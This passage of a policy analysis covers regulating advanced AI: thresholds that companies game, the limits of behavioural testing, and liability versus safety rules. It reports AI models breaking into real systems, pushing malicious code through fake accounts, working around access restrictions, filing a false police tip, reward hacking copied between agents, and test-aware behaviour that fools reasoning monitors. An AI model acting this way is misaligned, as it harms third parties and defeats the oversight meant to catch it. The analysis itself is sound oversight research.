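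The 2022 line did leave Chinese developers with worse chips than they would otherwise have had. Its mistake was to cover only chips that met both conditions, which let Nvidia avoid it by weakening whichever feature its customers would miss least. The final version of California's SB 1047 had a similar flaw.

### Calling a car Level 2

Carmakers have had less need to change their products, because which side of the line a car falls on depends on how they describe it. SAE International, an engineering association, divides driving automation into six levels. Levels 0 and 1 cover warnings and simple assistance. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a human driver watches the road and remains responsible. At Level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, but the driver must take over on request. Level 4 needs no driver within set limits, such as one city in good weather,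 and Level 5 needs none anywhere.

A driving system's level reflects the role its manufacturer designed it to play, not how well it drives. Two cars could drive identically, mistakes included, and still have different levels because only one manufacturer expects the driver to supervise.

California requires a permit to test vehicles at roughly Level 3 and above. Permit holders must use trained test drivers and report crashes and any times a driver had to take over. In December 2016 Uber put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without a permit, arguing that they were not autonomous because a person still had to monitor them. The state revoked the registrations of 16 cars within a week, and Uber moved them to Arizona.

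Tesla used the same argument with more success. It told California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that its "Full Self-Driving" software for city streets was a Level 2 system. That classification let ordinary customers supervise the unfinished software, while a higher level would have required trained testers. Tesla had a serious case, since the software did need a driver's attention, and calling it autonomous might have encouraged people to look away. Critics replied that Tesla was plainly developing a car that would drive itself, and that a prototype Level 4 system should be classed as Level 4 even while it still makes mistakes.

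Federal regulators avoided this dispute in June 2021, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered manufacturers to report serious crashes in which an automated system, including a Level 2 system, had been on within 30 seconds of the impact. Manufacturers must report more about higher-level systems, but they cannot avoid the order by labelling a system Level 2.

In December 2023, after the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had examined hundreds of crashes, Tesla recalled more than two million cars to improve how its Autopilot system checks that drivers are paying attention. Four months later the agency began investigating whether the fix was good enough. In October 2025 it opened another investigation, covering about 2.9 million cars, after reports that cars using Full Self-Driving had gone through red lights and into the wrong lane.

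In 2022, California's DMV accused Tesla of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". A judge agreed in 2025, and that December the DMV gave Tesla time to correct its marketing. In February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had done so and would avoid a 30-day suspension of its licence to sell cars. By then customers had been using the city-street software for more than five years.

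The crash reports covered cars that the testing rules had missed, which is good evidence for triggers based on behaviour. But regulators got most of their information from accidents on public roads, while a testing permit would have applied before the first accident, so a better definition of a test vehicle would still have been worth having.

### What "High" required

An AI company may write the line, measure its own model against it and interpret the wording. OpenAI promises in its *Preparedness Framework* not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had treated as High in cybersecurity.

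As a precaution, OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the model passed the company's thresholds on three tests, which covered finding and exploiting security flaws, exploiting them consistently, and carrying out an attack from start to finish. Each test had limits, and none involved a well-defended target. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule it out, so it added protections against misuse, such as monitoring conversations and checking the identity of some users.

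The dispute was about a different danger, that the model itself might act against its developer. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that the framework also required safeguards against this at the High level, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the group argued this broke SB 53, which makes large developers follow the safety frameworks they publish.

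OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In a system card note, the company called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in substitute tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, answered that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

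OpenAI's reading may be what its staff had always intended, but it made the safeguards depend on an ability that the company could not measure well. OpenAI admits in the system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy, and its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* had listed long-range autonomy as a research area rather than a tracked category. OpenAI treated its uncertainty about cybersecurity as a reason for caution, but it accepted weak tests of autonomy as grounds for leaving safeguards out. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

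California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public finding had followed by September 2026, when Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over OpenAI's governance, described the alleged violation only as something that "some have claimed". Meanwhile, in May, OpenAI had published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. The group says this framework is narrower than the older Preparedness Framework. For example, it applies largely to models that OpenAI releases, while the Preparedness Framework also covers models used only inside the company.

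OpenAI said in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework as well. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons: the break-in at Hugging Face, and early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the level above High. By then, the incident and the more capable model had led the company to pause some training and extend its monitoring, which was more than it had done in response to an argument over wording.

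Contract law has a rule that would help with disputes of this kind, under which courts may interpret an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. If SB 53 treated safety frameworks the same way, a developer would have to clarify its wording before a release, when clear wording might put it at a disadvantage, rather than afterwards.

### How companies game a standard

A standard has no number to stay below, so companies try to influence how and when somebody applies it. Delay is often enough, because an AI company could replace a model several times in the more than three years it took to decide Tesla's marketing case. The company can also make the case expensive. If California had to spend $5 million proving that a developer broke its own framework, and the maximum penalty was $1 million, officials would hesitate to sue.

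Selective reporting is easier still. Suppose an unsafe model has a one-in-five chance of passing any given behavioural test by luck. A company that runs five independent tests and publishes only the best result has a 67% chance of being able to publish a pass (1 − 0.8⁵). A company could also avoid finding out that its model misbehaves. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI was not running the monitors that read its models' written reasoning on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and that it took a week to realise its own models were responsible. There is no sign that OpenAI switched the monitors off to avoid bad news, but companies have a reason to record less if the law penalises only recorded misconduct. Even an honest company would be misled by a model that behaves better when it recognises a test.

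Companies can also try to influence the regulators themselves. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) lists the familiar methods of lobbying, hiring former regulators and shaping the wording of rules. It recommends a waiting period before officials can join AI companies, public records of private meetings, and regulators with enough technical expertise to check what companies tell them.

One advantage of behavioural evidence is that a dramatic incident is hard to argue away. Two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, a group of state attorneys general wrote to the company that it had failed to confirm that its isolated testing environment was in fact isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They did not have to interpret a framework to make that point. However, their letter was not a penalty, and most misconduct will be less dramatic.

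Gaming a rule is usually easier to detect than gaming a standard. Askenazy and colleagues could find the false reports because they clustered at a known number, and anyone could compare the H20's score of 2,368 with the limit of 2,400. A company that has persuaded an agency to accept a weak test leaves no such evidence. This favours rules, provided that somebody examines the evidence and has the power to respond.

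### Making a line harder to game

The most direct way to remove a notch is to make the cost rise gradually. The legal scholar Adam Kolber calls a law "smooth" if a small change in the facts brings a small change in the legal consequences, and "bumpy" if it can bring a large one. Suppose the duties in the opening example cost $2 million for each 10²⁵ FLOP above the line, instead of $20 million at once. A developer that goes to 1.3 × 10²⁶ gains $15 million and pays $6 million, so it no longer has a reason to stop at the line.

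Lawmakers can easily make some duties increase gradually with model size, such as hours of outside testing or the frequency of audits. They cannot do this with a ban or an order to withdraw a model, where half-measures may be useless. A gradual law also needs accurate measurement across the whole scale, not only near one point. But a developer that hides 10²⁵ FLOP saves only $2 million anywhere on the slope, while hiding the same amount under the notch could save $20 million.

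Mehta proposes a similar system, based on international banking rules, for models that companies use internally. One of his measures multiplies a model's training compute by two ratings between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model can act and the other for how many systems and users it can affect. Safeguards would become stricter as the score rose. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and rated 0.5 on both would score 5 × 10²⁵. If its developer argued both ratings down to 0.4, the score would fall by 36%, to 3.2 × 10²⁵.

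Banks have gamed their own estimates of risk in the same way. Regulators responded by setting a floor, so a bank's estimate of its risk-weighted assets must count as at least 72.5% of the figure a standard formula gives. With the same floor, the developer's score could not fall below about 3.6 × 10²⁵. Mehta suggests that standard tables for the two ratings could serve this purpose, but nobody has yet calibrated them. He accepts that his figures are estimates and could give false assurance if officials treated them as established measurements.

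Using several measures also helps, as long as meeting any one of them brings a product under the law. Under such a rule, Nvidia could not have avoided the law in 2022 just by slowing the H800's connections. But using more measures also causes more false alarms. If three independent measures each wrongly catch 5% of harmless products, together they catch about 14%.

A moving threshold makes it harder for companies to time their releases, as Mehta argues, but it has to move faster than they can redesign. The chip rule changed after a year, which was far too slow. Mehta would therefore adjust the requirements over weeks or a few quarters, and tighten them immediately after a dangerous test result. In France, by contrast, since a 2019 reform some duties apply only after a firm has had more than 50 employees for five years in a row, so it has less reason to hide a temporary rise. That delay may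 be sensible for works councils, but an AI model would be obsolete long before the duties began.

Regulators can remedy false measurement more simply, by using numbers that the company does not control. Askenazy and colleagues recommend that French officials check firm sizes against payroll data they already hold. For AI, this would mean comparing developers' reports with cloud bills, chip purchases and electricity use. Such checks would not help with a product like the H20, whose specifications were accurate and public.

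For those products, lawmakers could borrow from tax law. Many countries let officials disregard an arrangement whose main purpose is to avoid tax. An AI law could likewise cover a model just below a threshold if its developer stopped there mainly to escape the duties and the model was about as dangerous as those above. The condition about danger keeps the law from punishing companies for building safer models, but officials would have to judge both motive and risk, which brings back much of the uncertainty that the threshold removed. The power would work best if officials used it rarely and published their reasons, and if companies had a right of appeal but could not buy an exemption by sharing their revenue.

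## How well observed behaviour predicts later behaviour

A regulator who judges models by their conduct gives companies fewer numerical thresholds to stay under, but has to assume that a model will keep behaving as it has. Suppose Alder's developer fixes the fault that caused the escape from the test network, then repeats the trial 3,000 times without another escape. If Alder still escaped in 1% of such jobs, the chance of seeing no escapes in 3,000 trials would be less than one in ten trillion. The developer can therefore be confident that no common fault remains, at least in that kind of job.

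Testing could miss a rare fault. If a model fails in a fraction *p* of trials, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how large *p* could be before this chance drops below 5%. For small *p* the answer is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 3,000 clean trials, Alder might still escape once in every 1,000 jobs. If customers gave it a million jobs a day, it could escape up to 1,000 times a day.

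The developer would need 3 million clean trials to bring the bound down to one in a million. That is feasible for questions a model answers in seconds. But if each trial takes an agent ten hours, even 10,000 copies working at once would need about four months, and the developer might have replaced the model by then.

The bound also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the jobs the model will do. Suppose the 3,000 trials consist of 30 scenarios, each repeated 100 times, and whether Alder escapes depends entirely on the scenario. The developer then has only 30 independent observations, and up to about 10% of the situations that customers create could lead to an escape. The testers would learn much more from a new scenario than from repeating an old one.

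### Situations that nobody tested

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

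Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed a risk of misconduct this severe. Its testers had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was a simulation and had no solution within the permitted scope. Running the existing tests more times would not have filled that gap. Anthropic has since added such an exercise, but it expects that other gaps remain.

Even well-chosen tests describe only the version the testers examined. Kwon and Casper point out that companies can continuously retrain the models they use internally and connect them to other systems, because no customer needs a stable version. Alder's 3,000 clean trials would be weaker evidence about Alder after it had learned from the company's private code and gained permission to start training runs. A regulator could require new tests after every material change, but the developer would usually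 decide which changes are material.

### Volkswagen and products that recognise a test

A product can also pass a test by behaving differently during the test than in normal use. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as the steering wheel's position and the car's speed. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test but weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

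The cars would have kept passing further laboratory tests. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by fitting measuring equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The 3/*n* bound would have been useless to a regulator here, however large *n* was, because the cars behaved differently in the laboratory than on the road.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, but an AI model can come to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and current models often do. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, reported that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from automated audits. Such figures are probably too low, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The newer Fable 5.2 showed more of this awareness than the weaker models in Kaplan's comparison. Anthropic's *Risk Report*,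 published in August 2026, lists as a limitation of its argument that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Suppose Alder recognises four out of five trials as tests and never escapes during those, even if it would escape at work. Only 600 of the 3,000 clean trials then count as evidence. The upper bound on its escape rate rises from one in 1,000 jobs to one in 200, or up to 5,000 escapes a day. If Alder recognises every trial, the developer has learned nothing about how it behaves unobserved.

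Regulators cannot correct for this by assuming that models always behave worse in real use, because a model that mistakes a real situation for a simulation may do more harm than it otherwise would. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet it had reached was simulated. Anthropic's researchers reran the episode from various points, editing the evidence to make the situation look more real. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that its reasoning was biased towards whatever let it finish the task.

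Anthropic then built a simulated version of the incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. In a real case they might stop, or they might convince themselves, as Mythos 5 did, that it was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real world.

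The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%), though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. In one of those 9 runs, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether they improved because of better training or because they recognised the test. A regulator would have to settle that question before approving the newer models based on their behaviour.

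Test recognition makes capability thresholds less reliable too, because a model that recognises a test of a dangerous skill may perform below its ability. The August risk report lists the possibility that models have stronger hidden capabilities than Anthropic believes. A success still proves that the model has the ability, whether or not it recognised the test. But a company that wants to show that its model is below a capability threshold has to rely on failures, which are no more reliable as evidence than good behaviour during a test.

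### Agents that learn from their neighbours

A model may also behave differently depending on the other agents around it. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School ran 17 experiments in which about 20,000 AI agents had to solve programming problems. One of the tests of each agent's code was faulty, so no correct solution could pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the faulty test, which is a form of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how work is graded).

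In some experiments the agents worked alone. In others they could open a shared record of their teammates' code, labelled to show what the checker had accepted or rejected. The largest experiment used networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No other agent's work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
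| A teammate's cheat, after review by another AI that rejected nearly all cheats | 34% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| In a network, no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| In a network, at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 of these agents alone and counts 70 cheats. A customer who runs 1,000 of them in teams, after an automatic check has missed one cheat, could get about 940 cheats with the same model and the same rule against cheating. Small changes in wording also had large effects. When single agents read one extra sentence saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated.

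Cheating carried over to new work in some settings but not in others. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had begun with an empty record. The difference largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem, although an official who had seen only the first would have expected widespread cheating.

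Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat, though by the 3/*n* rule this is compatible with cheating in up to about 3.6% of such cases. Vaid also cites work by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

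Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the percentages are not estimates of how often deployed agents cheat. But something similar has happened without a planted cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that worked on mathematical proofs and shared a library of accepted results. One agent found a flaw in the grader. That agent's fraudulent proofs entered the library automatically, and other agents found them there while looking for good technique.

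Regulators could respond by testing agents in teams as well as alone, including with teammates that misbehave. But there are too many possible teams to test them all, and customers will keep creating new ones, so regulators also need to know what agents do once people are using them.

### What companies find in use

Real use gives developers much larger samples. If Alder does a million jobs in a day without a failure, and its developer would have noticed any failure, the 3/*n* bound is three in a million. But if the developer's monitors notice only one failure in ten, a day with no detected failures is compatible with about 30 failures.

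On 9 October 2026 the company published Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of misconduct by Claude on real websites:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form that it should not have submitted
- working around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
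- using link-shortening services to get round the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages

Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

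A failure can go unnoticed for a long time. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Nobody was hurt, but a plausible tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person long before Anthropic knew of it.

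Haiku 4.5 was a small model and already old by July. A capability threshold aimed at the most advanced models would probably have missed it, which supports Frazier and Reddie's point about small models in sensitive jobs. The case is also evidence against relying on incident reports, because a legal deadline that runs from when an incident is discovered, as California's does, would have started only after most of the two months had passed.

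Anthropic's first search for the earlier break-ins also missed an incident. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but overlooked a set of transcripts from exercises that also had internet access. In August, staff came across these while preparing material for METR and found a fourth incident, from January. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. They found no other case as severe. Developers can use their records to answer a regulator's questions months later, but an early count of incidents may be too low.

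Monitors can also miss dangerous behaviour. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the break-ins. Those that block actions as they happen caught them reliably, but those that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to conclude that the internet was simulated and so nobody was at risk.

People can agree on what a model did and still disagree about how to interpret it. In July, Anthropic described the first three break-ins as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe they were attacking simulated targets. Six weeks later, it concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed, and that their behaviour was misaligned. An agency deciding in July whether to restrict Mythos 5 would have relied on an interpretation that Anthropic soon abandoned.

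### Low risk because of limited ability

The August risk report argued that, as of July 2026, there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models. It relied on several claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment would probably have shown up in tests, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. METR published its assessment of this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to their alignment training or the company's safeguards.

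METR's reviewers called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report, so METR judged only the evidence Anthropic had chosen to write down.

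This gives some support to capability thresholds, because a regulator looking only at observed behaviour would have relied on the part of the case that METR found weakest. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is the chance that a model is able to cause one, times the chance that it would try, times the chance that safeguards would fail. If these are 1%, 10% and 50%, the chance of a catastrophe is 0.05%. If the first figure rises to 50% and the others stay the same, it is 2.5%, fifty times as high, even though nobody has seen the model behave any differently. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how a record of good behaviour could become much less reassuring from one model to the next.

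However, limited ability is reassuring only for a while. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined a different danger, that AI could speed up AI research beyond people's control. METR again found the catastrophic risks low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for this danger. Two groups of experts with access to confidential data could not agree with certainty on whether the models had crossed a capability threshold.

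Once a model can cause a catastrophe, officials deciding whether to let anyone use it would need the behavioural evidence that METR found inadequate. METR's review is therefore a good reason both to avoid relying on behaviour alone today and to improve the evidence about behaviour before models become that capable.

### Evaluators inside the companies

One way to improve that evidence is to give outside evaluators access inside the company. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help attackers or competitors. The evaluators would see that information and publish reasoned conclusions about the risks. Anthropic also said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

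EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's six-person team has company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings, but it cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). These terms are better than those of the October review, which Anthropic could have blocked, though it didn't block or redact anything. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

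OpenAI announced its own arrangement in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter as much as a redaction if customers are already using the model.

Greater access has so far brought heavier redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which studied the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. METR's later study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic involved much more sensitive company information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026),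 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers.

METR could at least tell readers that this had happened and describe some of what was missing. Its highest-level conclusions about risk appeared without restriction, but outsiders cannot check how it reached them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that partway through the study Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. The study took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. Anthropic's earlier search for break-ins had covered 481 million transcripts.

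In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. He wrote in September, before the access terms were public. METR has since published critical reviews, which counts against the suggestion that its ties have silenced it. His point about authority still stands, and METR itself has noted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions.

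Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank, unlike an AI company, cannot end its supervisor's visit. Kwon and Casper draw a similar comparison with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now includes embedded evaluators among the five elements he wants in legislation. A statute could stop companies from withdrawing access after an unwelcome finding. It could also require evaluators to give officials the unredacted version of each report, since the need to protect a training method from competitors doesn't justify withholding it from the regulator who has to decide whether the model is safe.

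## Whether oversight can wait for harm

Regulators can agree more easily on whether people have died than on what a test result means, which they can dispute for months. Much of the law applies only after harm has occurred. Under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, a company that carelessly injures people has to compensate them, and the prospect of paying gives it a reason to be careful. No official has to decide beforehand which products are dangerous. If this worked for advanced AI, legislators could leave most of the choices about thresholds and tests to developers.

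In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) compared liability for harm already done with safety rules that apply before anyone is hurt. He identified four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

### Shavell's four factors

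Developers usually know much more about their models than officials do. This favours liability, which leaves the choice of precautions to the party with the best information. But developers' information advantage is smaller than usual with AI, because they cannot reliably predict what their own models will do, and governments know some things that developers don't, such as which groups are trying to build weapons. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) considers a case in which only the regulator knows part of the risk. If companies underestimate that part, the threat of lawsuits won't make them careful enough, and a safety rule can correct this.

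The second factor, ability to pay, matters most for catastrophes. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and a company with $100 billion could spend $2 billion on a precaution that cuts the probability from 1% to 0.5%. Society's expected loss would fall by 0.5% of $1 trillion, or $5 billion, so the precaution is well worth its price. But the company can't pay more than the $100 billion it has, so its expected liability would fall by only $0.5 billion, and it declines. The precaution would pay for itself only if the company had at least $400 billion. Even a company valued at more than that might not have enough left after a catastrophe, because its shares would collapse.

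These figures assume that the company has to pay whether or not it was careless. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If courts counted the precaution as reasonable care, taking it would remove the company's whole expected liability of $1 billion (1% of $100 billion), but the precaution would still cost more than that.

Lawyers call a party "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay for the harm it might do. Shavell (2005) points out that such parties also engage in dangerous activities too often. If the company expected a profit of $3 billion from its model, it would release the model without the precaution, because its expected liability is only $1 billion, even though the expected harm to society is $10 billion.

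Insurance could help, since an insurer would charge less to a company that took the precaution, but companies would probably not buy enough voluntarily. Shavell's *The judgment proof problem* (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of liability cover. Seven-tenths of his premium pays for losses that he would never have had to bear. For the AI company, the share would be nine-tenths. The law would therefore have to make insurance compulsory, and the insurers would need to be able to pay $1 trillion.

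Victims also have to know whom to sue. The cybersecurity newsletter BagheeraAltered (2026), in *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill*, reports that AI agents tried to break into a Canadian government website. The research firm Transluce found that their tactics resembled earlier activity it had attributed to OpenAI, but it did not confidently attribute these attempts to the company. Canada found no sign that the agents had got in, but a successful attack could be just as hard to trace. If victims in the example had only a 50% chance of identifying the company, the precaution would save the company $0.25 billion instead of $0.5 billion.

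Even victims who know which model was involved can struggle to win a lawsuit against its developer. Patients injured when the gang used Alder to attack their hospital would have to persuade a court that the developer's carelessness, as well as the gang's crime, caused their injuries. According to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, a House Democrat has proposed draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

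The last factor, cost, favours liability. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, argues that negligence is cheaper to enforce because courts examine a company's care only after harm has occurred, whereas regulators also have to check companies that would never have hurt anyone. If regulators spent $10 million a year on each of 20 developers, they would spend $200 million a year, while a $100 million lawsuit once a decade would average $10 million a year. That difference could decide the matter for ordinary accidents, but the precaution in the example brings society a net gain of $3 billion, enough to pay for 15 years of inspections.

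Shavell concluded that liability suits the typical accident and that the law should directly constrain activities with serious hazards to health or the environment. Bad tax advice from a chatbot is like the typical accident, since the customer knows who supplied the chatbot and the supplier can afford to pay. An epidemic started with a model's help belongs with the serious hazards. Liability would have no effect on the risk of human extinction, because no one would survive to bring a claim.

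### Adding liability to regulation

Lawmakers can use both systems. Shavell's model shows why that often works better than either alone. The regulator in the model cannot see how dangerous each company is, so it has to set the same standard for all of them. Suppose that a company which spends *x* million dollars on care has an accident with probability 1/(1 + *x*), and that the accident would cost *h* million dollars. The total expected cost is

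*x* + *h*/(1 + *x*)

which is lowest when *x* = √*h* − 1. If one developer's accident would cost $100 million and another's $900 million, they should spend $9 million and $29 million. A regulator who knows only that the average is $500 million would make both spend about $21 million, which is too much for the first and too little for the second.

If the second developer can pay the full $900 million, liability gives it a reason to go beyond the standard and spend $29 million. The regulator can then lower the standard so the safer developer no longer overspends. But if the second developer has only $100 million, the threat of lawsuits would make it spend just $9 million, and liability adds nothing to the standard. A company with $100 billion that could cause $1 trillion of harm is in much the same position, though liability would still influence how it handles smaller accidents.

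Dario Amodei of Anthropic similarly thinks that the law needs regulation "in addition to" liability, as quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei holds that AI companies should be responsible for the harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, and that complying with AI legislation should not protect them from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, agrees and thinks that liability alone would fail because the incentives don't line up.

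The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that fear of lawsuits can stop companies from doing valuable things when an innovation benefits society more than it benefits the innovator. For example, a model might earn its developer $1 billion and bring the public $10 billion in benefits. If the developer expected lawsuits, some of them mistaken, to cost it $1.5 billion, it would not release the model. Schwartzstein and Shleifer would therefore let compliance with safety standards remove liability entirely in some situations and only reduce the penalties in others.

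This argument depends on how much the regulator knows. In the example with two developers, full protection would give the more dangerous one no reason to spend more than the $21 million the standard requires. Reduced penalties would still give it some reason to spend more, so they seem safer while regulators understand AI poorly.

### Misuse and loss of control

Oversight based on behaviour can begin before harm occurs, because a model may show warning signs first. How much warning officials can expect depends on the kind of danger. Amodei writes that misuse depends on what safeguards developers put in place and how they test them. Loss of control depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

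When a person misuses a model to do harm, the model's behaviour gives little warning, because it may explain a laboratory technique to a terrorist exactly as it would to a student. Developers can test whether the model refuses dangerous requests, but a refusal matters only if the model could have helped, so this test also depends on capability. A foiled plot would be a warning, but officials may not hear of any plot until one has succeeded.

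The US government has already acted on evidence of this kind. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) cites Anthropic's explanation that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to find security flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them. The combination of a dangerous ability and a weak safeguard alarmed the government.

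In loss of control, the model acts against its developer's wishes, and there is more reason to hope that small failures will come before large ones. A model that tends to evade restrictions will probably do so in minor ways, and the break-ins of 2026 may have been warnings of this sort. But a warning helps only if somebody notices it, believes it and acts on it in time. If these steps have chances of 80%, 70% and 60%, a single warning leads to effective action 34% of the time. With five independent warnings, the chance that at least one leads to effective action rises to 87%. But if the same faulty monitor would miss all five, the extra warnings add little.

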